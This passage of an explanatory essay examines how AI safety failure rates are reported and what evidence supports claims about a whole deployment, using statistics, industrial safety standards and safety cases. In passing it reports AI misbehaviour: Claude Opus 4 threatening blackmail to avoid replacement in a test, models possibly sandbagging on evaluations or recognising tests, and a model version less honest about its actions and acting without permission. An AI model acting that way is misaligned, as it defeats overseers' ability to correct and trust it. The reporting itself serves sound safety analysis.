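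Reporting the percentage of safe actions instead of the failure rate also makes systems harder to compare. An agent that is 99.99% safe seems barely better than one that is 99.9% safe, yet over 73,000 actions the first would average about 7 failures and the second 73. Reporting this way can hide progress as well as risk. Anthropic's even-handedness score, measured through the API, rose from 86.2% for Sonnet 5 to 97.9% for Sonnet 5.5. The rise is 11.7 percentage points, but the shortfall from a perfect score fell by 85%.

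A small rate is probably clearest as a count, such as "2 unsafe outputs in 2,000", which includes the sample size and sounds no more positive or negative than it has to.

### Averages across categories and products

Companies often combine several kinds of failure into one score. Superagent (2025), which sells safeguards for AI agents, publishes a safety score from 0 to 100 that averages results across categories including data protection and factual accuracy. If two categories count equally, a model that scores 100 on one and 60 on the other gets the same 80 as a model that scores 80 on both. A hospital that cares mainly about data leaks needs the separate category scores. Superagent says it doesn't expect perfection, and that the score is useful for comparing models and finding where they fail.

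The average can be even less informative when the weak category is small. Suppose only 20 of the office agent's 2,000 test cases were payments, and both failures were among them. The overall failure rate is 0.1%, but the rate for payments is 10%, with an interval from about 1% to 32%. At the 10% rate, an agent making two payments a day would get one wrong every five days on average.

Refusals cause a similar problem if a report counts them as successes. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions designed to provoke made-up facts, and that their accuracy on the rest was still low. Suppose a model refuses 70 questions out of 100 and gets 15 of the other 30 wrong. A careful report would give both its error rate over all the questions, which is 15%, and its error rate over the questions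 it answered, which is 50%.

A model's score can also differ from the score of a product that contains it. Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, where the system prompt tells Claude to engage even-handedly with different viewpoints, and 41.4% of the time through the API. It did better than Sonnet 5 on claude.ai, where Sonnet 5 scored 52.9%, but slightly worse through the API. Anthropic reports both settings side by side, so a company building its own product can see that the claude.ai result may not apply to it.

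### "Safer than its predecessor"

The claim that a new model is safer than an older one depends on the tests chosen, though it sounds modest because it doesn't promise safety outright. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a new model safer, it means only that the model did better on "a set of evals someone built".

Models may rank differently on another set of tests. Superagent found that neither the GPT nor the Claude family had become steadily safer by its measure. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were high points, and later releases scored lower. This may reflect Superagent's choice of tests more than any real decline, but a developer's report of steady progress could likewise reflect the developer's choice of tests more than any real improvement.

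A developer's method of choosing which version to release can also produce an apparent improvement. nostalgebraist, a blogger who writes about language models, noted that Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of Claude 4 during training and used the results to guide further training. He inferred, though Anthropic had not said so, that training would continue until the model passed enough of the tests. If so, any model Anthropic released was bound to do well on them.

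Even without any training on the tests, choosing the snapshot with the best score makes the failure rate look lower than it is. Suppose the office agent's developer has ten snapshots, all with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and tests each on a different set of 2,000 cases. There is a 77% chance that at least one will have no failures. If the developer releases that one, it can truthfully report zero failures, down from two for the previous version, although nothing has improved. Testing the chosen snapshot again on fresh cases would correct this.

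### What Anthropic recommends

Anthropic warned about such problems in October 2023, when its *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* described many existing sets of tests as limited in how accurately they could indicate a model's abilities or safety. The November 2026 post gives advice based on that warning.

Much of the advice concerns construct validity, which means that a test measures what its designers want to know. Refusal rates often fail to do this. For example, a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that rewards refusals but fail a person in crisis who needs support and directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to answer legitimate questions while withholding operational details that would help someone cause harm. It therefore recommends measuring both how often a model rejects harmless requests and how often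 it complies with harmful ones. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for researchers applying for its grants, Anthropic also asks for a precise definition of a pass and a fail.

Anthropic also wants tests to follow whole conversations, because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest a plan to target vulnerable people. In Anthropic's tests, a second model plays the user and responds to the first model's replies, so the conversation can develop differently each time. A conversation fails if any reply is inappropriate.

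This scoring rule is sensible, but it changes what the percentage means. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being inappropriate, about 2% of 20-reply conversations will fail. A developer that follows Anthropic's advice could therefore publish a failure rate about 20 times higher than a competitor that scores single replies, even if their models behave identically. Readers can interpret the difference only if both developers say whether they are scoring replies or conversations.

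Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to check AI graders against human experts, publish the statistical uncertainty, and document the test setup well enough for others to repeat it. Publishing the uncertainty is meant to let readers tell real improvements from noise, and the Transparency Hub's comparison of 41.4% with 45.7% falls short of that standard.

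Even a well-made safety test is far from a deployment guarantee. Anthropic's post defines such a test as essentially the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The customer is asking about 73,000 inputs, most of which the developer has never seen.

### Results without an argument

A report can state its numbers accurately without explaining why they are reassuring. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this in 2025. He was writing about tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, rather than rates of unsafe behaviour. But the gap between a result and a conclusion about safety is the same.

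OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI reported. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but could not yet do so. According to Stein-Perlman, it did not explain how it reached that conclusion or which result would have changed it. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on three simulated computer networks and reported only that it did generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already succeeded on two of them. Anthropic still ruled out dangerous hacking ability.

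Stein-Perlman also objected to testing methods that could make models look less capable than they were. DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on an AI research test with one attempt per task, and later at about 0.72 with several. Anthropic had planned to give models ten attempts but gave them only one on some tasks. He said that someone at Anthropic whom he considered reasonable disagreed with him about this, and that he couldn't yet reproduce that person's argument.

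Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reached a similar view of published biology tests. It found that only question-and-answer benchmarks could be clearly interpreted, because they usually come with example questions. Such benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies disclosed too little about their other tests for readers to tell what a given performance meant.

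A similar criticism applies to tests for misalignment. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, points out that a clean result is reassuring only if the test reliably catches misaligned models. Suppose that one in ten models trained in a certain way has a dangerous tendency, and that models without it always pass. If the test catches 95% of the dangerous models, a pass lowers the risk from 10% to about 0.6%, but if it catches only half, a pass lowers the risk to about 5%. A reported pass looks the same in both cases, so a developer should also estimate how often its test would miss the problem.

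Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report does more to connect evidence to conclusions. It gives arguments for each of its numbered claims and grades them in words from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely". In a section on limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari notes the report's further caveat that models might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities.

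Some of the evidence will probably stay private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing everything could help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic has instead given a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it listed the public evidence it had used, including its own measurements. Readers can judge such a review better than a bare statement that an outside expert approved the model.

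Evaluators often acknowledge limits to their work that readers will miss if they see only a table of scores. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative outside the settings tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls evaluations proxies, because nobody can put a model in every possible environment.

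### How people judge repeated risk

Even a correctly reported rate can make a system seem safer than it is if readers don't realise how quickly small risks add up. Psychologists have studied this with other hazards.

*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) compared two ways of describing the danger of driving. On a single car trip, an American driver had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of dying and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of dying rises to roughly 1% and the chance of a disabling injury to roughly 33%.

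About 10% of the people who saw the single-trip figures said they would wear seat belts more often, compared with 39% of those who saw the lifetime figures. In the first group, 54% supported laws requiring protection in cars, as did 78% in the second. These were stated intentions and opinions, so the results don't show how many people changed their habits.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, found the same difficulty in a setting without danger. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the first bet, which wins 50% of the time, although the second wins 52% of the time. The low chance on each try seems to have made them underestimate the chance of drawing a red marble over all seven.

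In *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, De la Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019) studied how people judge flood risk. One group of participants severely underestimated the chance of at least one flood over a long period, while another moderately overestimated it. Those who underestimated it made riskier insurance choices. Giving people the figure for the whole period instead of the yearly one improved both their estimates and their choices.

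None of these experiments used AI safety figures. Engineers who read system cards may be better at this arithmetic than the participants were, though a manager buying an office agent may not be. A simple experiment could test whether "0.1% per action" and "73 a year" lead buyers to different decisions.

For an AI agent, the expected number of failures is usually easier to defend than a lifetime percentage, which also depends on how failures cluster.

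### Two cases about accuracy claims

Regulators have challenged companies over accuracy figures for AI products. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sharing patient data with the company. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than 1 in 100,000.

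Paxton alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had represented its rate accurately. It agreed that when it advertises such figures, it will either explain what they mean and how it calculated them or have an independent auditor check them. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products. The settlement imposed no fine and did not establish the true rate.

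The required explanations would let readers judge how much to trust the figure. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 outputs takes about 300,000 outputs with no severe errors. The figure also depends on what counts as severe. If a wrong dose counts only when it could kill the patient, the rate will be much lower than if any wrong dose counts.

In the second case, the test didn't match the product's advertised use. Workado, an Arizona company, claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the tool had been built for academic writing, although Workado advertised it for a much wider range of text. According to the FTC, in independent testing the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, which is little better than guessing.

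Workado settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC made its order final in August 2025. Workado may no longer advertise the accuracy of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence. It also had to notify customers and must report to the FTC on its compliance.

Both cases show which parts of a claim officials may question, although neither concerned the rate of unsafe actions by an AI agent, and a settlement doesn't bind other companies as a court ruling might. A company that advertises its office agent as "99.9% safe" should expect officials to ask what counted as unsafe and whether the test resembled its customers' work.

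### Provoked failures reported as everyday behaviour

The same confusion between tests and ordinary use can make a system seem more dangerous than the evidence supports. In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from emails that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as sharing Claude's values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

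The BBC reported this under the headline *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* (2025), which suggests that the threat of removal is enough. But Anthropic had deliberately designed the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement, and reported that the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when they were available. The article did include Anthropic's statement that such extreme actions were rare and difficult to provoke.

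The chance that a session with the model involves blackmail is the chance that a situation like the test scenario arises, multiplied by the chance that the model then resorts to blackmail. The test measured only the second, at 84%. If one session in a billion were like the scenario, the overall chance would be 0.84 in a billion. If one in a thousand were, it would be 0.84 in a thousand. Nobody had measured how common such situations were, so the 84% could not show whether blackmail was common or rare in everyday use.

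The result also matters even though Anthropic provoked it. A company that gives a model access to private emails and a reason to resist its instructions has recreated part of the scenario, and it now knows that the model may behave as it did in the test.

Readers can misapply good news in the same way. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) reports that Claude's refusal rate fell from 0.83% to 0.04%, and tells daily users that they have probably already noticed the improvement. But Anthropic measures this rate on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Someone who makes 20 such requests a day would go from about one refusal every six days to one every four months. A person who mainly asks for help with spreadsheets may rarely have been refused even before the change.

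### The office agent in a headline

The developer of the office agent could announce its result like this:

> New office agent is 99.9% safe

A critic with the same two failures could write that the agent "makes unauthorised payments", which would be just as misleading. An accurate sentence is longer:

> The developer chose 2,000 test cases, each ending in a single tool call. The grader labelled 2 of the outputs unsafe, a rate of 0.1% (with a 95% interval of 0.012% to 0.36% if the cases are a fair sample of their kind). Nobody has yet measured the rate in customers' offices or late in long sessions.

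## What would support a claim about the whole deployment?

Engineers who design chemical plants and aircraft have made claims about whole deployments for decades, and they begin by choosing a unit. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has two kinds of target. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, such as a valve that shuts down a reactor in an emergency, the target is a probability of dangerous failure per demand. For a system that acts more often or constantly, such as a controller that keeps a turbine below a safe speed, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

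| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The failure rate should be measured per unit of whatever accumulates as people use the system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, distinguish failures per demand, failures per execution of a program and fatal events per mile. If an agent can do harm through a sequence of harmless-looking steps, as OpenAI's long-running model did, the unit has to be the session.

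Choosing the wrong unit can make a system look far safer than it is. If every unsafe action is dangerous, the office agent's 0.1% failure rate would be respectable for an emergency valve, on the border between levels 2 and 3. But the agent acts 73,000 times a year, so the hourly column applies. It averages one dangerous failure every 120 hours, which is over 800 times the maximum rate for level 1.

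Aviation regulators want each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. They based this target on accident records. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than that rate of one in 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each a hundredth of the total.

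Aircraft manufacturers calculate risk from the failure rates of individual parts and from how those parts back each other up, rather than by testing an aircraft for a billion hours. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Both industries can't measure failure rates that low in software, so they mostly prescribe how developers must write and check it. These methods are hard to apply to a language model, because it has no parts with known failure rates and no lines of code that an inspector could trace back to a requirement.

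### Failure-free use

The rule of three applies to real use as well as to tests, and real use has the right mix of work, but gathering evidence this way is slow. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, which assumes no prior knowledge of the failure rate, one office agent would need to run for 99 years without a failure to have a 99% chance of another failure-free year.

Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, can support a stronger claim from the same record. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors can defend one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the conservative method requires only the part they can defend. The result is the most pessimistic one that any prior consistent with that part would give.

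Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the office agent cannot pay an unapproved account, because the bank accepts only payees on a locked list. The assessor has no view about the failure rate if that belief is wrong. After n actions without such a payment, the chance of t more is at least

$$\min_{0\le p\le 1}\ \frac{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-p)^{n+t}}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-p)^{n}}$$

The numerator is the chance of getting through all n + t actions without a failure, and the denominator is the chance of getting through the first n. The minimum occurs at a failure rate p that is high enough to cause failures later but low enough that it could have caused none so far. If θ is 90% and the agent has completed one year without a failure, that rate is about 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a second year without a failure is at least 97.4%.

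| Confidence that the failure is impossible | Bound for next year, before any use | After 1 clean year | After 10 clean years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.96% |

Starting with 90% confidence that a failure is impossible, reaching a 99% chance of a clean year takes about three and a half clean years instead of 99. The main objection to the method is that this result depends mostly on the 90%, which needs its own justification. A locked list at the bank is a decent justification. Nobody has a comparable one for failures that only the model's own judgement prevents, because a model that picks its words partly at random rarely has exactly zero chance of doing anything. Weakening "impossible" to "at most 1 in 10 billion actions" would barely change the table. A single failure also invalidates the argument, since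 it proves that the failure was possible.

The formula also assumes that actions fail independently and at a constant rate. Salako and Zhao relax the independence assumption by adding a second unknown, the chance that an execution fails if the previous one failed.

### Waymo's crash record

Some deployments are large enough to measure directly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

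| Crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

Three crashes is a small number, but if the human figure is right, the 95% interval for the last reduction still runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo corrects the injury comparison for crashes that human drivers never report to the police, using a federal estimate of 32%. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The data include hardly any driving in snow and none on motorways, and Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day.

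Even with this much driving, Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately. The RAND study's minimum was 275 million miles, and that was for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo nevertheless calls the data "unequivocal" in a September 2026 post and says that at least 841 people avoided injury. The 841 is an estimated difference in the number of crashes, and "at least" accounts for crashes that hurt several people but not for error in the estimate.

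The record also combines many software versions, because splitting it by version would leave too few crashes to compare. It is therefore better evidence of the service's effect to date than of how the next release will perform. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough.

An office agent's developer could easily accumulate as many actions as Waymo has miles, but it would lack a human error rate to compare them with. American police record crashes, and a federal order requires Waymo to report its own. Nobody keeps a public count of how often human clerks pay the wrong supplier.

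### Limiting the exposure

A developer that can't show a low failure rate can still keep the risk low by letting the agent do less, usually through a staged release. Waymo announced in July 2026 that its first driverless rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would be for employees only, and that its new vehicle would drive with a specialist on board. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model moves from sandboxed research to use by staff and then to the public, with a safety review before each step.

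*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes *confidence bootstrapping*, which links the size of each stage to the conservative bound. Safe operation in one stage tightens the prediction for the next. In the example with 90% confidence, one copy that has operated safely for a year has at least a 97.4% chance of another safe year. If the developer moves straight to ten copies, the lower bound on the chance that all ten operate safely falls to 92.7%.

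Early stages may be weak evidence about later ones, however. Employees' requests may differ from customers', and a month is a short trial. Ten office agents take about 60,000 actions in that time. If none is unsafe, the upper bound from the rule of three is still between three and four unsafe actions per copy per year.

Caps limit the most harmful actions. With 584 irreversible actions a year and a 0.1% failure rate, the office agent had a 44% chance of at least one irreversible mistake. If it is allowed to take only 50 of those actions a year without approval, the chance of a mistake among them is about 5%, and a person has to approve about ten actions a week. A limit on the size of each payment reduces the damage from a mistake rather than its probability.

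A risk budget sets a limit δ on the total risk and gives each step a share of it. An even split works only if the developer knows in advance how many steps there will be. To avoid that, step t can be allowed δ/(t(t + 1)), which equals δ/t − δ/(t + 1). When the shares are added up, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\delta}{t(t+1)}=\delta\left(1-\frac{1}{T+1}\right)<\delta$$

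The total stays below δ however long the deployment lasts and however the failures are related, but the allowance for each action shrinks quickly. With δ at 1%, the office agent's first action may carry a risk of 0.5%, its hundredth about one in a million, and its last of the year about two in a trillion. By the second day, the allowance is already smaller than it would be if δ were split evenly across the year's actions.

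The rule suits rarer steps better, such as the release of a new version. The tenth version would be allowed a 0.009% risk, which is strict but imaginable. Someone still has to put an upper bound on the risk of each step, and if those bounds are too low, the real total can exceed δ.

### Proofs and bounds computed at run time

A proof could supply such limits before anyone observes a failure. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The plan requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does, assuming the world model is right. Other people can check the proof without trusting the AI or its developer.

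A modest version is already feasible for the office agent. A developer could prove that the payment software never sends more than $5,000 without an approval code, whatever the agent asks it to do. That proof would cover every action of every copy, including requests no tester thought of.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a bound for less tidy situations in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Before each action, a separate system considers many theories of how the world works, weighted by the evidence so far. In a simplified version of the idea, it discards theories whose probability has fallen below a threshold and takes the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts:

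$$\text{risk of action } a\ \le\ \max_{h\ \text{still plausible}}P(\text{harm}\mid a,h)$$

Suppose the office agent receives an email saying that a supplier has changed banks. Under one theory, which has a probability of 97%, such emails are nearly always genuine. Under another, which has a probability of 3%, thieves send 40% of them. Averaged over both theories, the risk of paying a thief is a little over 1%. The cautious bound is 40%, so the system blocks the payment until a person has phoned the supplier.

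The bound can hold over a whole deployment because evidence rarely makes a true theory look very unlikely. If the true theory starts with a probability of 20%, the chance that its probability ever drops below 1% is at most 5%, however long the system runs. An operator could therefore set a risk budget for the deployment, subtract the bound for each action taken, and allow a new action only when its bound is within what remains.

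But the true theory has to be among those considered. The more theories the system includes, the more likely one of them is to predict disaster for a harmless action, and an agent that avoids every such action may do very little. Checking every theory is also impractical for anything as varied as office work, and a shortcut that misses a theory predicting disaster can make the bound too low.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it. Defenders of formal verification can reply that a world model may include uncertainty, and that writing the assumptions down lets other people challenge them, but this only helps with the assumptions people notice. The $5,000 proof does not establish whether a thief tricked the manager into approving a payment.

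The specification can fail even when the world model is accurate. An agent that sends a thief ten payments of $4,900 has obeyed the $5,000 rule. The developer could add a daily limit, but "do nothing that the company would regret" has no agreed mathematical form. For now, proofs seem most useful for narrow software around the agent and much less useful for the agent's judgement.

### Safety cases

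A safety case can combine a proof about the payment software with test results, operating records and evidence about the people who approve payments. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends specifying the unacceptable outcomes, arguing that each part of the system is unlikely to cause one on its own, and then examining how the parts might cause one together. A diagram shows which claims rest on which evidence. Developers can also assign a probability to each claim and combine these probabilities into an overall estimate.

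The office agent's error rate is difficult to combine with a reviewer's miss rate because the same convincing invoices may fool both. The agent would make an average of 0.584 irreversible mistakes a year. If a reviewer checks every irreversible action and misses 2% of the mistakes, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is about 1.2%. If the reviewer misses 30%, the chance is 16%. A test with randomly planted errors could give the 2% figure even if the reviewer misses 30% of the agent's actual mistakes.

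On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The documents would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. OpenAI calls full safety cases its "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

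According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the proposal also requires another member of staff to look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and the company must have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

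These conditions are stronger than those of most published evaluations. But The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company, so a customer could not cite such a case as evidence about a year of office work. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the full proposal would be a large improvement on current practice but did not know whether it would be enough.

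Safety engineers had raised broader doubts before OpenAI's proposal. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have sketched so far. They define a safety case for a given context, so a case about a model in general is incomplete.

Older industries have also produced bad safety cases. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its writers had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe and treated the document as a record of that belief.

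Outside auditors could make that less likely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to rely on what the company says. Only the highest level would rule out significant deception by the company, and the top two are not yet feasible.

### New versions, tools and users

A new group of users changes the mix of work. If the office agent moves from the accounts department to the legal department, its results on each kind of task may still hold, and the developer can reweight them to match the new mix. But the lawyers may also bring tasks that the accountants never had.

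A new tool adds a kind of action with no safety record. If the agent gains the ability to sign contracts, a million emails handled without a failure are almost no evidence that it will sign contracts safely. The tool may also make old actions more dangerous, for example by letting a misread email lead to a signed contract.

A new model version can change the failure rate on everything. Some work on self-driving cars applies evidence from an old version to a new one by assuming that the new one is an improvement. That assumption needs strong support. Suppose the old version had a 1% risk of failure over the next year, and the developer is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. If the developer has no evidence about how much worse it might otherwise be, the worst case is that it would be certain to fail, which makes the overall risk 10.9%. With 99% confidence, the worst-case risk is about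 2%.

A new version is sometimes worse than the last. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, as thezvi recounts from a Wall Street Journal interview, it was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go ahead without permission. OpenAI also warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next, because more capable models are better at spotting artificial tests.

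Risk can rise even if the model stays the same, because people start to trust it with more. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considers sabotage by AI models very unlikely to cause catastrophic harm if the models can't reliably do complex work and people review them closely. It would consider such harm highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with little oversight. For example, a company might stop reading its office agent's emails after a good first year, but the agent earned that trust while the company was still reading them.

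Brundage and colleagues point out that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore recommend that every audit finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them fails.

### A claim that someone can check

A claim about the office agent could follow this template. The numbers are invented.

| Part | What to state | Example |
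| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | What counts as one action, and as one failure | One payment sent to the bank. A failure is a payment to the wrong account, even if the bank later returns the money. |
| Exposure | Number of actions, period and copies | Up to 600 payments by one copy over 12 months |
| Conditions | Version, tools, safeguards, users and kind of work | This model and system prompt, payments of up to $5,000, payees on the locked list, requests from accounts staff |
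| Bound | The highest probability or number of failures | At most a 2% chance of one or more failures |
| Confidence | How sure the developer is, and by what method | 95%, from failure-free payments sampled from comparable offices, assuming independent failures |
| Withdrawal | What ends the claim | Any confirmed failure, a new version or tool, a 601st payment, a week without working monitoring, or the end of the 12 months |

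One wrong payment would not disprove the 2% bound, but the developer should then suspend the claim, because it was based on a record with no failures. The developer can make the claim again once it has explained the failure and recalculated the bound.

Narrowing the claim makes it much easier to support. Showing a 1% yearly risk over all 73,000 actions took about 22 million clean trials. The narrower claim takes about 89,000 clean payments, which 100 copies would make in roughly 18 months. If the developer replaces the model every three months and has to count real payments separately for each version, it would need about 600 copies. Each version would then reach the required number just as its replacement arrived.
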